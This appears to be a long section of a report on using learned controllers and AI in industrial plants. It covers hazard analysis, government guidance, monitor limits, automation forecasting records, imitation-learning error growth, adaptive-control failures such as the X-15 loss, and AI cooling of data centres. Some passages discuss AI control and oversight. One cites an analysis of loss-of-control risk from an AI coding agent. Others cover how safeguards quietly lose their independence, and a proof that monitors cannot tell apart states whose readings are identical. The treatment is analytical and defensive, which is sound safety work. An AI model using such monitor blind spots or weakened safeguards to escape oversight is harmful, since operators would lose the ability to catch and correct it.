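The analyst draws a diagram of the control structure, showing who or what gives commands and what information comes back. It includes the learned controller and the shutdown system, as well as the operator, the manager who sets energy targets and the supplier who updates the software.

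**Unsafe control actions.** For each command, the analyst considers four ways it could cause harm. The table applies them to the learned controller's command to open the coolant valve.

| Way to cause harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command when the plant needs it | The valve stays nearly shut while the temperature climbs |
| Giving the command when it is dangerous | The valve opens when the reactor is already too cool, and unreacted feed builds up |
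| Giving it at the wrong time | The valve opens after a runaway reaction has started |
| Applying it for the wrong length of time | The valve stays open until the reaction almost stops |

**Loss scenarios.** The analyst asks why the controller might do each of these things. For example, it might cool the reactor too much because its score rewards low steam use and it has no reading for unreacted feed. The analyst then turns each answer into a requirement, in this case that a separate device must stop the feed whenever the reactor releases much less heat than the feed should produce.

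This analysis finds the danger in the cool reactor without predicting how likely the controller is to cause it. It is harder to apply to a learned controller than to ordinary software, because a learned controller has no written rules to examine. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced part of the analysis with experiments. They trained a simulated delivery drone, split its mission into stages and tested how well it avoided a tree in different winds. It succeeded every time in still air, 95 percent of the time in a wind of 4.5 metres a second and 55 percent of the time at 9 metres a second. They concluded that it should fly only in winds up to 4.5 metres a second.

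An operating limit like this removes the need to predict what the drone would do in a storm, because the drone doesn't fly in one. But the evidence for the exact limit is thin. The researchers flew 20 test runs in the main conditions. If the 95 percent also comes from 20 runs, 19 of which succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 75 percent. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss rare failures and that a real drone may fail in ways their simulator doesn't show.

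In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used STPA and two related methods to analyse an AI coding agent at an imaginary AI company. They found that a correct intervention can fail because it comes too late, and that small variations in everyday work can gradually make safeguards less independent. Safeguards at a chemical plant could lose their independence in the same way. If one of two sensors breaks, a maintenance team might connect both the alarm and the shutdown to the other, and the share of upsets that defeat both safeguards could rise from 0.1 percent to 5 percent without anyone noticing.

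The results also depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to list different hazards from the same information, and Barrett and colleagues know of no method that guarantees a complete list. Language models can now help write the list, but using them introduces new errors. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and finds dangers including tampered system descriptions and reports released with unresolved errors. If the plant's owner used the same model to look for hazards and to filter alarms, a gap in the model's knowledge of chemistry could affect both.

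### The December 2025 guidance

Government advice on AI in industrial plants follows much of this reasoning. On 3 December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). The document advises owners to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. Owners who choose AI should test it away from the live plant, keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and decide in advance what level of performance will trigger that return. They should also get suppliers to agree on when operators can switch AI features off. Where possible, the plant should send data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the control network.

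The guidance's clearest restriction is that large language models (LLMs) and similar AI "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. "Almost certainly" stops short of a ban, and all the advice is voluntary. Because the guidance refers to "AI such as LLMs", it is also unclear whether the restriction covers a controller trained only on reactor data. Koelemij is stricter and would keep every adaptive or probabilistic system out of the safety layers.

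The restriction applies to safety decisions, so it doesn't stop AI from controlling a process. For process control, CISA and its partners advise owners to limit active control by AI unless a person can intervene in its decisions. The NSA, the US intelligence agency that helped write the guidance, lists human involvement in critical decisions among its main recommendations (NSA, 2025). Relying on human oversight is probably the weakest part of the advice. CISA and its partners warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant by hand. Wiener and Bainbridge gave the same reasons for doubting that a human supervisor can catch a fast machine's mistakes. An automatic return to the old controller doesn't depend on an operator noticing the problem in time.

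The guidance also identifies tighter coupling as a risk, but it doesn't specify how to measure it or how independent safeguards need to be. An owner who followed all the advice could still have the shared fault that makes accidents 50 times as frequent.

### Unnamed hazards and growing industries

A bound protects only against the hazard it describes. Suppose the reactor's limit is 200 degrees and its temperature is 150. The simple barrier function gives h = 50, which is safe. But the reactor also contains enough unreacted feed to heat it by another 70 degrees. A better function would subtract that possible rise, giving h = 200 − 150 − 70 = −20, which is unsafe. Both functions are mathematically valid, and only someone who knows the chemistry would choose the second. Normal accident theory implies that there will always be some interaction nobody thought to include.

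The better function is also harder to use, because the plant may have no sensor for unreacted feed. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on what any monitor can do in this situation. Suppose two conditions of the plant require different safe decisions. If a is the chance that the monitor allows an unsafe action, b the chance that it blocks a useful one, and d how well the readings distinguish the two conditions, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly, then

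a + b + d ≥ 1.

Two reactors can be at the same temperature while one is nearly free of unreacted feed and the other is full of it. Warming the first is harmless, but warming the second could start a runaway reaction. If all their readings are identical, d is 0, and a monitor that allows warming in 90 percent of harmless cases must also allow it in at least 90 percent of dangerous ones. More computing power can't fix this, so the plant must either add another sensor or forbid warming in both cases.

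Even a successful intervention can cause trouble elsewhere. A shutdown makes a reactor safe, but it also suddenly cuts the reactor's demand for steam, which disturbs the boiler house and neighbouring units. Some systems have no safe state. Switching off a power grid, for example, protects its equipment but leaves hospitals and water pumps without electricity.

Safety layers also don't show how fast automated industry will grow, although growth affects how good they need to be. If 1,000 reactors each have one accident in 10,000 years, there will be about one accident a decade among them, or about five a year with the shared fault. If the number of reactors grows tenfold and the safeguards stay the same, there will be about one accident a year, or about fifty with the shared fault. To keep to one accident a decade, a regulator would then have to require safeguards ten times as good, and would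 need to know about the growth early enough for plants to install them.

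## What the record of automation forecasts shows

Forecasters have been predicting the growth of automation since the early 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have now passed. They usually expected machines to gain new abilities sooner than they did. Their forecasts of how many machines firms would buy have been wrong in both directions, and some of those for 2026 were far too low.

### Five famous cases

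The American consultant John Diebold popularised the word "automation" with his book *Automation: The Advent of the Automatic Factory* (1952). He believed that engineers already had most of the technology they needed, and that firms should redesign their products and processes around it instead of building machines that copied human workers. Refineries and chemical plants became largely automatic, but factories that assemble separate parts still employ millions of people more than 70 years later. The book's title set no deadline, so nobody can say exactly when the forecast failed. Diebold's advice about redesign has lasted better, and Binder now makes a similar point about plants built for simple grippers.

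Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 robots welded and painted car bodies, but no machine could repair a pump or clean a house. Simon also expected people to stay employed, because they would move to the work at which machines had the smallest advantage. The United States had many more jobs in 1985 than in 1965, but this hardly tests his reasoning, since the machines he expected had not been built.

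In the early 1980s General Motors planned to have about 14,000 robots by 1990, and it spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment. Reporters covering its showpiece factory in Detroit described robots painting each other instead of the cars. Meanwhile, GM and Toyota jointly ran an older plant in Fremont, California, with far less automation. Womack, Jones and Roos found in *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990) that workers at Fremont needed about 19 hours to assemble a car, compared with 31 at a conventional GM plant in Massachusetts. GM had misjudged what robots would do for productivity.

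Tesla bought the Fremont plant in 2010 and repeated part of the mistake there. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wanted a highly automated line that would make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017. Tesla made about 800 in the last week of that year. It then tore out a network of conveyors that didn't work, added a more manual assembly line in a tent, and reached 5,000 a week at the end of June 2018. Musk had admitted in April that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake". Tesla met his production target only six months late, but with less automation than he had planned.

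Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated in *The Future of Employment* (2013) that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They had 70 occupations labelled by hand as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations. They were estimating what machines could technically do, though many people quoted the figure as a forecast of job losses. The United States has since added more than 20 million jobs, which is compatible with their estimate. In 2016 Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at the tasks within each job rather than at whole occupations and estimated that 9 percent of jobs in OECD countries were at high risk, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the method.

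People retell these cases because the forecasts went wrong or became notorious. Engineers who correctly predicted that robots would take over the welding of car bodies get little attention. Measuring how often technology forecasts fail requires choosing a set of them before knowing the results, or at least scoring every forecast on a list.

### Studies that scored many forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony J. Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list and reported the results in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. "Very likely" should mean well over half, so Kahn and Wiener were overconfident about most fields. They did well in computing and communications, the field that changed fastest,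 where the panel judged about 80 percent of their forecasts correct.

Kott and Perconti (2018) found a similar difference in military forecasts. They had experts assess predictions from the 1990s about army technology in 2020. The predictions were fairly accurate overall, but much more accurate for gathering and processing information than for equipment with physical effects. For industry, this suggests that forecasts about control software deserve more credit than forecasts about robot hands or plant construction times. However, two studies are limited evidence, and both cover forecasts that somebody thought worth publishing.

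Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues compared forecasting methods in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013). Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best for predicting when something would happen, while experts were better at predicting whether it would happen. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early, which contradicts the impression left by Simon and Tesla. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but Fye and colleagues could not explain why.

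Forecasts of human-level AI are less reassuring. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 predictions that gave a date. More than a third placed the event 15 to 25 years after the prediction, a range that includes Simon's twenty years. Experts' dates were much like those of amateurs. Most of the dates had not yet passed, so the study gives no hit rate, but the clustering and the similarity between experts and amateurs are reasons to doubt that the predictions were based on any measurement.

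### Forecasts of industrial robots

The International Federation of Robotics, a trade association, forecasts how many industrial robots factories will install in a given year, so its forecasts are easy to check. The table compares four of these forecasts with the federation's own later counts.

| Forecast made in | For the year | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2018 | 400,000 | 422,000 | 5% too low |
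| 2018 | 2021 | 630,000 | 517,000 | 22% too high |
| 2023 | 2023 | 590,000 | 541,000 | 9% too high |
| 2025 | 2025 | 575,000 | Over 600,000 | At least 4% too low |

The federation made its largest error after several years of rapid growth, which it expected to continue. Installations instead fell in 2019, before the pandemic had closed any factories. The forecasts are still respectable. Robots of this kind have been on sale for decades, their buyers are mostly established manufacturers, and annual installations rarely change by more than a fifth.

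According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the number of industrial robots in use grew by 9 percent in 2025. At that rate, it would double in about eight years. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If the 2029 forecast is off by as much as the two three-year forecasts in the table, installations that year will be between about 660,000 and 850,000, though two errors are too few to establish a reliable range.

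China is the most likely source of a larger error. It accounts for 59 percent of installations, and installations there grew by 20 percent in 2025. The federation's *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026) forecasts growth of 5 to 10 percent a year until 2029. If growth stayed at 20 percent, China would install about 730,000 robots in 2029, nearly as many as the federation forecasts for the whole world.

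### Humanoid robots in 2026

Forecasts of humanoid robot shipments have been much less stable. The investment bank Morgan Stanley first predicted that China would ship 14,000 in 2026, then 28,000 and then, in June, 50,000. NDTV (2026) dates the first figure to January, but Chen (2026), in *China's robot rush*, reports that the bank had already doubled it by the end of that month. The bank attributed the June increase to new mass-production plans at several Chinese companies, government support and signs of customer demand.

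The first forecast was too low by any published count for China. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted over 19,000 Chinese shipments in the first six months. Whether 50,000 is also too low depends on which count is used. The table shows what five organisations published about the same six months.

| Organisation | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | What it covers |
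|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | World |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | World |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, China | Over 30,000 | Chinese companies only |
| A second Chinese industry body | Over 40,000 | Chinese companies only |

*Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives the lowest count and the alliance's figure, and *全球人形機器人 中包辦97%產量* (世界新聞網, 2026) gives the highest count. Reports based on IDC's data also differ. TechNode gives China 77.9 percent of IDC's world total, while *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) puts the share at 95 percent. One figure may cover robots shipped within China, and the other may cover robots that Chinese companies shipped to buyers anywhere.

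Morgan Stanley counts only robots sold to customers, not those made for research, testing or a company's own use. The bank could therefore be right about sales even if an industry body reports twice as many robots that year. On IDC's count, China would need to ship about 31,000 more robots in the second half of the year to reach 50,000, but on the highest count it had almost reached that number by June.

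Few of these robots work in factories. Counterpoint's figures, reported in 聯合新聞網's *全球機器人上半年出貨飆增三倍 陸企包辦五強* (2026), show that more than 60 percent went to entertainment, education, research and data collection. Manufacturing took 13 percent and logistics 5 percent, which comes to about 4,000 robots in six months. Factories install more industrial robots than that every three days. The forecasts underestimated sales, but those sales are weak evidence that humanoids have become useful workers.

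### Tesla's targets for Optimus

Forecasts for Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, have instead been too optimistic. Musk announced the robot in 2021. In April 2024 he said it would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of that year and that other companies would get theirs in 2025. By July he had moved both dates back a year (Morris, 2024). In January 2025 he predicted that Tesla would build roughly 10,000 robots that year. Tesla missed that target entirely, according to Electrek (2026), and a year later Musk admitted that no Optimus was doing useful work in the company's factories. Fast Company Middle East cites two people in the supply chain who say that Tesla built close to 1,000 before stopping production, which would be about a tenth of the target even if it built them all in 2025.

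Production has since grown quickly. Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026) summarises an investigation by the news site The Information, whose sources said that Tesla went from making a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Most of them are for testing and data collection. Those in Tesla's factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. Infobae's *Tesla ya fabrica cientos de Optimus a la semana* (2026) adds that small changes to a task can make the robot fail and that training it for a simple new task can take several days.

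The hands are also hard to manufacture. KultureGeek's *Tesla produit des centaines de robots Optimus par semaine* reports that people still have to fit more than 100 small parts in the hands and forearms manually, and that the touch sensors fail so often that Tesla has designed a replaceable glove for them. Because Optimus needs people to help assemble it, it is some way from the self-copying machines in the growth calculations.

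ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports that Tesla's next target is 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) reports a less definite timeline from Musk himself, who expects it to take at least a year and perhaps longer. At that rate, Tesla would make more than a million robots a year, compared with the about 600,000 industrial robots of all kinds that factories worldwide installed in 2025.

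Suppose Tesla was building 400 humanoid robots a week in August 2026. To reach 20,000 a week by December 2027, output would have to grow 50-fold in 16 months, doubling about every twelve weeks. The recent tenfold rise was faster than that, but from almost nothing. iProfesional's *Así es el plan de Tesla para producir robots humanoides* (2026) notes that the company has given no figure for its current output, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it is on pace to reach 20,000.

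Musk also expects early production to be "agonizingly slow" and later production "insanely fast", as Fortune (2026) reported in January. Many new products follow such a curve. But products that never become popular also start slowly, so slow early output does not confirm his forecast.

### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks scores his own predictions in public every year, which few forecasters do. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concludes that his 2018 predictions have held up well but were "a little too optimistic" overall. Many readers thought they were very pessimistic when he made them.

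He admits to several misses. He expected some city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031 to reserve it for driverless cars, and he now thinks this probably won't happen. He had also hoped that governments would pay for basic research on robots that help elderly people wash and get out of bed, but they didn't. He now considers his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic.

Brooks also failed to foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase its launches. The company had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026. The total grew by about 38 percent a year, which Brooks calls a very high rate for a complex technology. He did predict that AI's next big idea would arrive no earlier than 2023, but he didn't know it would be large language models.

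The scoring rules favour Brooks in one respect. Many of his predictions have the form "no earlier than" a certain year, so they count as correct even if the event never happens. In August 2026 he scored seven predictions before their dates had arrived. He had been too optimistic in predicting that suborbital tourist flights would run more than once a week by 2026. The other six had the "no earlier than" form, and he marked them all correct, including one that robots would not give elderly people physical help with several tasks before 2028. He is very probably right about that, but he now expects such robots to come much later than 2028, so the score does not reflect how optimistic he was.

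Another rule concerns events that seem to have happened early. Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose any pick-up point before 2032. Waymo may seem to offer this already in San Francisco, but Brooks puts such cases in a category called "hemming and hawing" because people still help the cars remotely. The distinction between remotely assisted and fully driverless cars matters for safety and cost, but applying it this way means that the forecaster decides afterwards what his forecast meant. To his credit, Brooks accepted remotely assisted taxis when he scored a different prediction, about service in 50 cities, although that made the prediction easier to refute.

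### Unstated conditions and changing definitions

A schedule for a new machine usually assumes that many things will go right. Suppose Tesla's target depends on better hands, reliable suppliers, capable software, enough magnets from China and enough buyers, and that each has an 80 percent chance of being in place on time. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five will be in place is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, so the plan as a whole will probably be late even though a manager could be reasonably confident about each part.

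Delays become more likely as the number of parts grows. Musk says that Tesla has about 10,000 components and production parts to sort out for the new line. If each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of stopping production in a given month, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one stoppage that month. An early part can rarely make up for a late one, because the line can't run until every part is ready, so delays tend to accumulate even when nobody is exaggerating.

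Forecasters also count different things under the same name. Years can pass between building a robot, shipping it and putting it to work. Musk predicted that 10,000 robots would be built, and Morgan Stanley predicts that 50,000 will be sold. The owner of the example plant cares only about robots that can check a pump without an engineer standing next to them. Forecasts of robots built or sold could come true while the number of robots that can do this stayed near zero.

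The machines counted as humanoid can also change. Brooks expects companies to keep calling their robots humanoid after replacing the legs with wheels and the hands with simple grippers. Morgan Stanley expects full-sized models to grow from 30 percent of Chinese humanoid shipments in 2026 to 70 percent in 2028. Someone checking a forecast in 2030 may therefore have to compare a count of large wheeled machines with a forecast that started from small walking ones.

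Forecasters' interests also matter, but an outsider can't tell from them whether a forecast is too high or too low. Musk gains if investors expect millions of robots. Brooks sells robots that compete with humanoids. The highest counts of Chinese shipments come from Chinese industry bodies. The robotics federation represents companies that would like large numbers, yet two of its four forecasts in the table were too low. An outsider should check a forecaster's past results before assuming bias.

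### How errors in growth rates compound

Even a small disagreement about growth rates becomes large over a decade. The table shows how many times larger a quantity becomes at two rates.

| Years | At 20% a year | At 60% a year | Second divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 110 | 18 |

If the true yearly rate is g and the forecaster assumes f, the forecast after n years is wrong by a factor of

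((1 + f)/(1 + g))ⁿ.

After one year, projections from the two growth rates in the table differ by about a third. That is less than the gap between the lowest and highest counts of humanoid shipments, so a year or two of such data isn't enough to tell which rate is right. The number of industrial robots is easier to forecast because it grows slowly. Assuming 11 percent annual growth when the true rate is 9 percent makes the forecast only 20 percent too high after ten years.

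A wrong starting point does less damage, because it multiplies every later figure by the same factor. In June Morgan Stanley also raised its forecast of Chinese humanoid shipments in 2030 from 262,000 to 446,000. The old forecasts, 28,000 in 2026 and 262,000 in 2030, implied growth of about 75 percent a year. The new ones imply about 73 percent. So the bank expected many more shipments in 2030, but no faster growth after 2026. If it had applied the new growth rate to its original 14,000, it would have predicted about 125,000 for 2030.

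Morgan Stanley has also predicted that a billion humanoids might be in use by 2050 (Fortune, 2025). If about 20,000 existed at the end of 2025, which is a rough guess, reaching a billion would take growth of about 54 percent a year for 25 years. At Falcon 9's growth rate of 38 percent, there would be about 60 million. Either number would transform factories, but the first is about 16 times the second. The bank more than tripled its forecast for a single year within months, so its figure for 2050 can hardly be more than an illustration.

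### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about industry, unlike one about the weather, can change the outcome it predicts by affecting what firms build. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this performative prediction in a paper of that name. They look for a stable prediction, one that remains the best available after people have reacted to it.

A simple version shows how this could work for robots. Suppose a respected bank forecasts F shipments and suppliers expand their factories in response, so that the actual number is

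20,000 + 0.5 × F.

A forecast of 14,000 leads to 27,000 shipments. If the bank then forecasts 27,000 for the following year, shipments reach 33,500. A forecast of 33,500 leads to 36,750, and later results approach 40,000, the stable prediction. The bank appears to have been too cautious every time, although each forecast helped cause the next increase.

Morgan Stanley's real forecasts rose in much the same way, but they would also have risen in a boom that no bank had influenced. Telling the two apart would require knowing what suppliers would have built without the forecasts. It is at least plausible that expectations lead companies to build factories. In 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：今年中國人形機器人產量年增94% 宇樹智元拿下八成市場* (2026), the market research firm TrendForce expects the robot maker Unitree's plan for 75,000 humanoids a year to make its suppliers of joints, hands and sensors expand too. It also thinks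 a successful stock-market listing would make it easier for the whole industry to raise money.

If each additional robot in the forecast led suppliers to add another robot to the market, the 0.5 would become 1 and no forecast would be stable. Forecasts and production would keep driving each other up until buyers or money ran out, which is one way a bubble can form.

Merton pointed out that predictions can also defeat themselves. Suppose a regulator publishes a correct forecast that 60 plants will have accidents next year under the current rules, then tightens the rules so much that only 30 do. The forecast was useful, but it will look like a false alarm when compared with the outcome. Something similar may be happening on a small scale at Tesla, which asked employees to wear sensor suits so that robots could learn from their movements. KultureGeek reports that some objected or refused because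 they thought they were training their replacements. Tesla then gave more of the work to dedicated teams.

Scoring a forecast only for accuracy therefore misses its influence on later events. The prediction of 10,000 Optimus robots in 2025 was badly wrong, but it may have helped attract the engineers and suppliers behind the faster growth of 2026, an effect nobody has measured.

### What the record can show about current forecasts

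For industrial robots, past forecast errors are a usable guide to the next few years. A supplier that planned for 806,000 installations in 2029 would be sensible to prepare for a fifth fewer, and to watch China in case there are many more.

The main lesson for a new machine from a single company is to expect delays without assuming failure. Tesla, for example, reached its Model 3 production target half a year late. If the owner of the example plant were offered humanoid maintenance robots for 2028, it would be better to base the decision on a contract that required payment only after the robots had done real work in the plant than on the delivery date. The owner should also keep the maintenance staff until the robots have done that work.

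The record is much less useful for judging forecasts of an industrial explosion. Simon and others were wrong about when machines would be able to do all human work, which is a good reason to distrust confident dates. But their errors are not evidence about how fast factories would multiply once such machines existed, because there have never been such machines. Past mistakes about the date of human-level AI therefore don't show that Binder's doubling times are wrong.

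Forecasts have also been too low, so past failures don't justify a general rule that automation always comes later than people say. Early forecasts of humanoid robots for 2026 were too low, and Brooks underestimated Falcon 9. In both cases a few companies found customers, or became their own largest customer, and expanded much faster than an informed observer expected. A regulator who relied on delays would have been unprepared for both.

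These forecasts were about numbers of machines, dates and jobs. An owner who wants to know whether the reactor's controller will still work well as the catalyst ages needs evidence from tests of that controller.

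## Whether tests predict how a learned controller behaves in a running plant

Suppose the owner of the example plant tests the learned controller for a month and nothing goes wrong. That is reassuring, but the owner wants to know how the controller will behave over the next ten years, as the catalyst ages, suppliers change and sensors wear out. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used. Ageing catalysts and new suppliers cause such shifts, and the controller can also cause them itself, because its commands affect its later sensor readings.

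### How small errors grow in a closed loop

Engineers can train a controller to imitate a skilled operator's commands. They can then test it on situations from the operator's records, counting how often it gives a different command. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) explains why a good score on this test can mislead. The records contain only situations that the operator's commands led to. After one mistake by the controller, the process may enter a state that the operator always avoided. The controller has no examples of what to do there, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

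Suppose the copy errs on a share ε of the recorded situations, a run lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). If a mistake affected only its own step, the expected extra cost would be at most εT. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 0.1. In a closed loop, Ross and Bagnell could guarantee only that

extra cost ≤ εT²,

which is 10, or a hundred times as much.

The cost comes close to this limit only if the copy can't recover from a mistake. If every step from its first mistake onward costs 1, a mistake at the first step costs 100 in total and a mistake at the last step costs 1. The expected cost is then about 4.9, roughly half the limit. If the process instead returns to normal after a mistake, and each mistake costs at most 5 in total, the expected cost is no more than about 0.5, provided that the copy's error rate is still 0.001 in the states it reaches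 by itself.

| What follows a mistake | Extra cost over 100 steps | Over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond that step | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Recovery, at a total cost of 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| No recovery | 4.9 | 19 |
| Ross and Bagnell's limit | 10 | 40 |

When the process recovers, doubling the length of the run doubles the total error, but without recovery the total error almost quadruples. A short trial can therefore make a controller that never recovers look much better than a longer run would.

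Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in 2011. The learned controller runs the process, and an expert marks the right command for each situation it reaches. Engineers then retrain the controller on the old and new data together, and repeat the cycle several times. In a racing video game, a controller trained this way stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training, while more recordings of ordinary human driving did not help. Another method is to disturb the expert's commands slightly during recording, so that the records include recoveries. Both methods deliberately take the process into worse states than usual, which is harmless in a game but would need a simulator or narrow limits in a chemical plant.

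Valves raise a further difficulty, because a command can be any opening between 0 and 100 percent. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie found cases in which the error of a controller trained by imitation grows exponentially with the length of the run, even though the process settles by itself after a disturbance. The result applies to simple controllers that turn each reading smoothly into one command. Some newer designs, such as those that issue several commands at a time, did better.

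The example reactor's controller learned by trial and error rather than imitation, so its training included states that its own mistakes led to, and Ross and Bagnell's limit doesn't apply to it directly. But it was trained in a simulator, and if the real reactor responds differently, its commands can still lead to states that its training didn't cover.

### What happened to adaptive control

Controllers that adjust themselves during operation are much older than modern machine learning. Engineers in the 1950s wanted them for fast aircraft, because the same movement of the tail has a strong effect in thick air and almost none in the thin air near space. The X-15 rocket plane flew through both thick and thin air in a few minutes. One of the three X-15s had an adaptive system from Honeywell called the MH-96. It adjusted its own gain, which is the strength of its corrections, by raising it until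 the controls began to oscillate slightly and then lowering it.

On 15 November 1967 an electrical disturbance degraded this aircraft's controls during the climb. The pilot, Michael Adams, misread an instrument and let the nose drift sideways until the plane went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. He recovered from the spin, but the MH-96 adaptive system then began to pitch the nose rapidly up and down. The gain should have fallen as the air thickened, but the oscillation kept the system from lowering it. The aircraft broke up and Adams was killed. Investigators attributed the loss of control mainly to distraction, the misread instrument and possibly vertigo. They attributed the break-up to the adaptive system.

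In simulations published in 2010, Zachary Dydek, Anuradha Annaswamy and Eugene Lavretsky found that an adaptive controller based on later theory kept a model of the X-15 stable in similar conditions. Much of that theory came from a dispute in the 1980s. Theorists had proved some adaptive controllers stable, assuming that the controller's equations had the same form as the real process. Charles Rohrs and colleagues tested this assumption in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985). They took a slow process that fitted the controller's equations and added a much faster response that the equations left out. A command signal that oscillated at certain frequencies, or a persistent disturbance in the measured output, could then make the controller raise its gain until the system became unstable. The proofs were correct, but real machines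 nearly always have some fast response that the equations omit.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes another failure, called "bursting", in which an adaptive controller works well for a long time, suddenly starts to oscillate, and then settles again. This happens because steady operation gives the controller too little information to keep its internal model accurate.

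In the example reactor, the temperature rises by 4 − 0.1u degrees a minute when the coolant valve is u percent open, so the temperature is steady when the valve is 40 percent open. Suppose an adaptive controller has to estimate the 4 and the 0.1. As long as the valve stays at 40, estimates of 1.6 and 0.04 fit equally well, because 1.6 − 0.04 × 40 is also zero. Over months of calm running, sensor noise can move the estimates from the correct values to these wrong ones without causing any visible error.

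Now a small disturbance warms the reactor by 1 degree, and the controller tries to remove 90 percent of the gap within a minute. Because it underestimates the coolant's effect, it opens the valve by a further 0.9/0.04 = 22.5 points. This actually cools the reactor by 2.25 degrees, leaving it 1.25 degrees too cold. The next correction leaves it about 1.6 degrees too hot. These swings finally move the valve enough for the controller to improve its estimates, and the reactor settles. An owner who had watched the calm months would have had no warning of the swings.

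Williams and Yampolskiy write that designers could not predict bursting because it appeared only when a controller ran a real plant. That may be true of the first cases. Once engineers knew the cause, they could reproduce bursting with arithmetic like this and design against it. They set bounds on the estimates, stopped adaptation when errors were no larger than the sensor noise, and pulled the estimates gently back towards trusted values. They could also move the valve slightly on purpose so that the controller kept getting information, though this made the process somewhat less steady.

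Many manufacturers chose the simpler solution of making controllers adapt less. A common type of PID controller has an automatic tuning function that tests the process for a few minutes, calculates the constants and then leaves them unchanged. Liu and colleagues separate the two stages similarly in their sorting workstation. Their agents reason while they build the program, but the program that runs the conveyor follows fixed rules, including how long to wait for an AI result and what to do if none arrives. A learned controller whose parameters stay fixed can't burst either, but it also can't adjust to an ageing catalyst. Somebody therefore has to decide when to retrain it, and each retraining produces a controller that nobody has tested in the plant.

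### Cooling systems and chemical plants under AI control

The most widely cited success is in Google's data centres, which are cooled mostly by ordinary industrial pumps, chillers and cooling towers. In 2016 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind reported that a system advising operators had cut cooling energy by up to 40 percent. Two years later Google let a newer version control the cooling directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, used neural networks to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chose the best combination within the safety limits. Average savings rose from 12 percent at first to about 30 percent after nine months.

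Google designed this system with distribution shift in mind. The software estimated its confidence in each prediction and discarded low-confidence actions. The local control system then checked the remaining actions against limits the operators had set. These limits were narrower than the equipment could handle, so Google deliberately gave up some savings for reliability. The operators could also return to conventional control at any time.

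Later results from other buildings were smaller but still useful. DeepMind and the cooling company Trane reported savings of 9 and 13 percent in live experiments at two commercial sites in 2022. Meta reported in 2024 that a controller trained in a simulator had reduced fan energy by 20 percent and water use by 4 percent in a pilot in one of its data-centre regions. Phaidra, co-founded by Jim Gao, who led much of Google's work, now sells such control to other owners.

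Yokogawa's software in Yokkaichi is the clearest success in a chemical plant. After the 35-day trial, it controlled the distillation column for most of a year before the owner formally adopted it, so it ran through both summer and winter. The larger installation at Fadhili uses the same learning method, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming. The blog pinishv reports that the process there became steadier and needed fewer manual interventions. The blog also calls this full autonomous control of critical infrastructure, which overstates the role of controllers that run a single unit.

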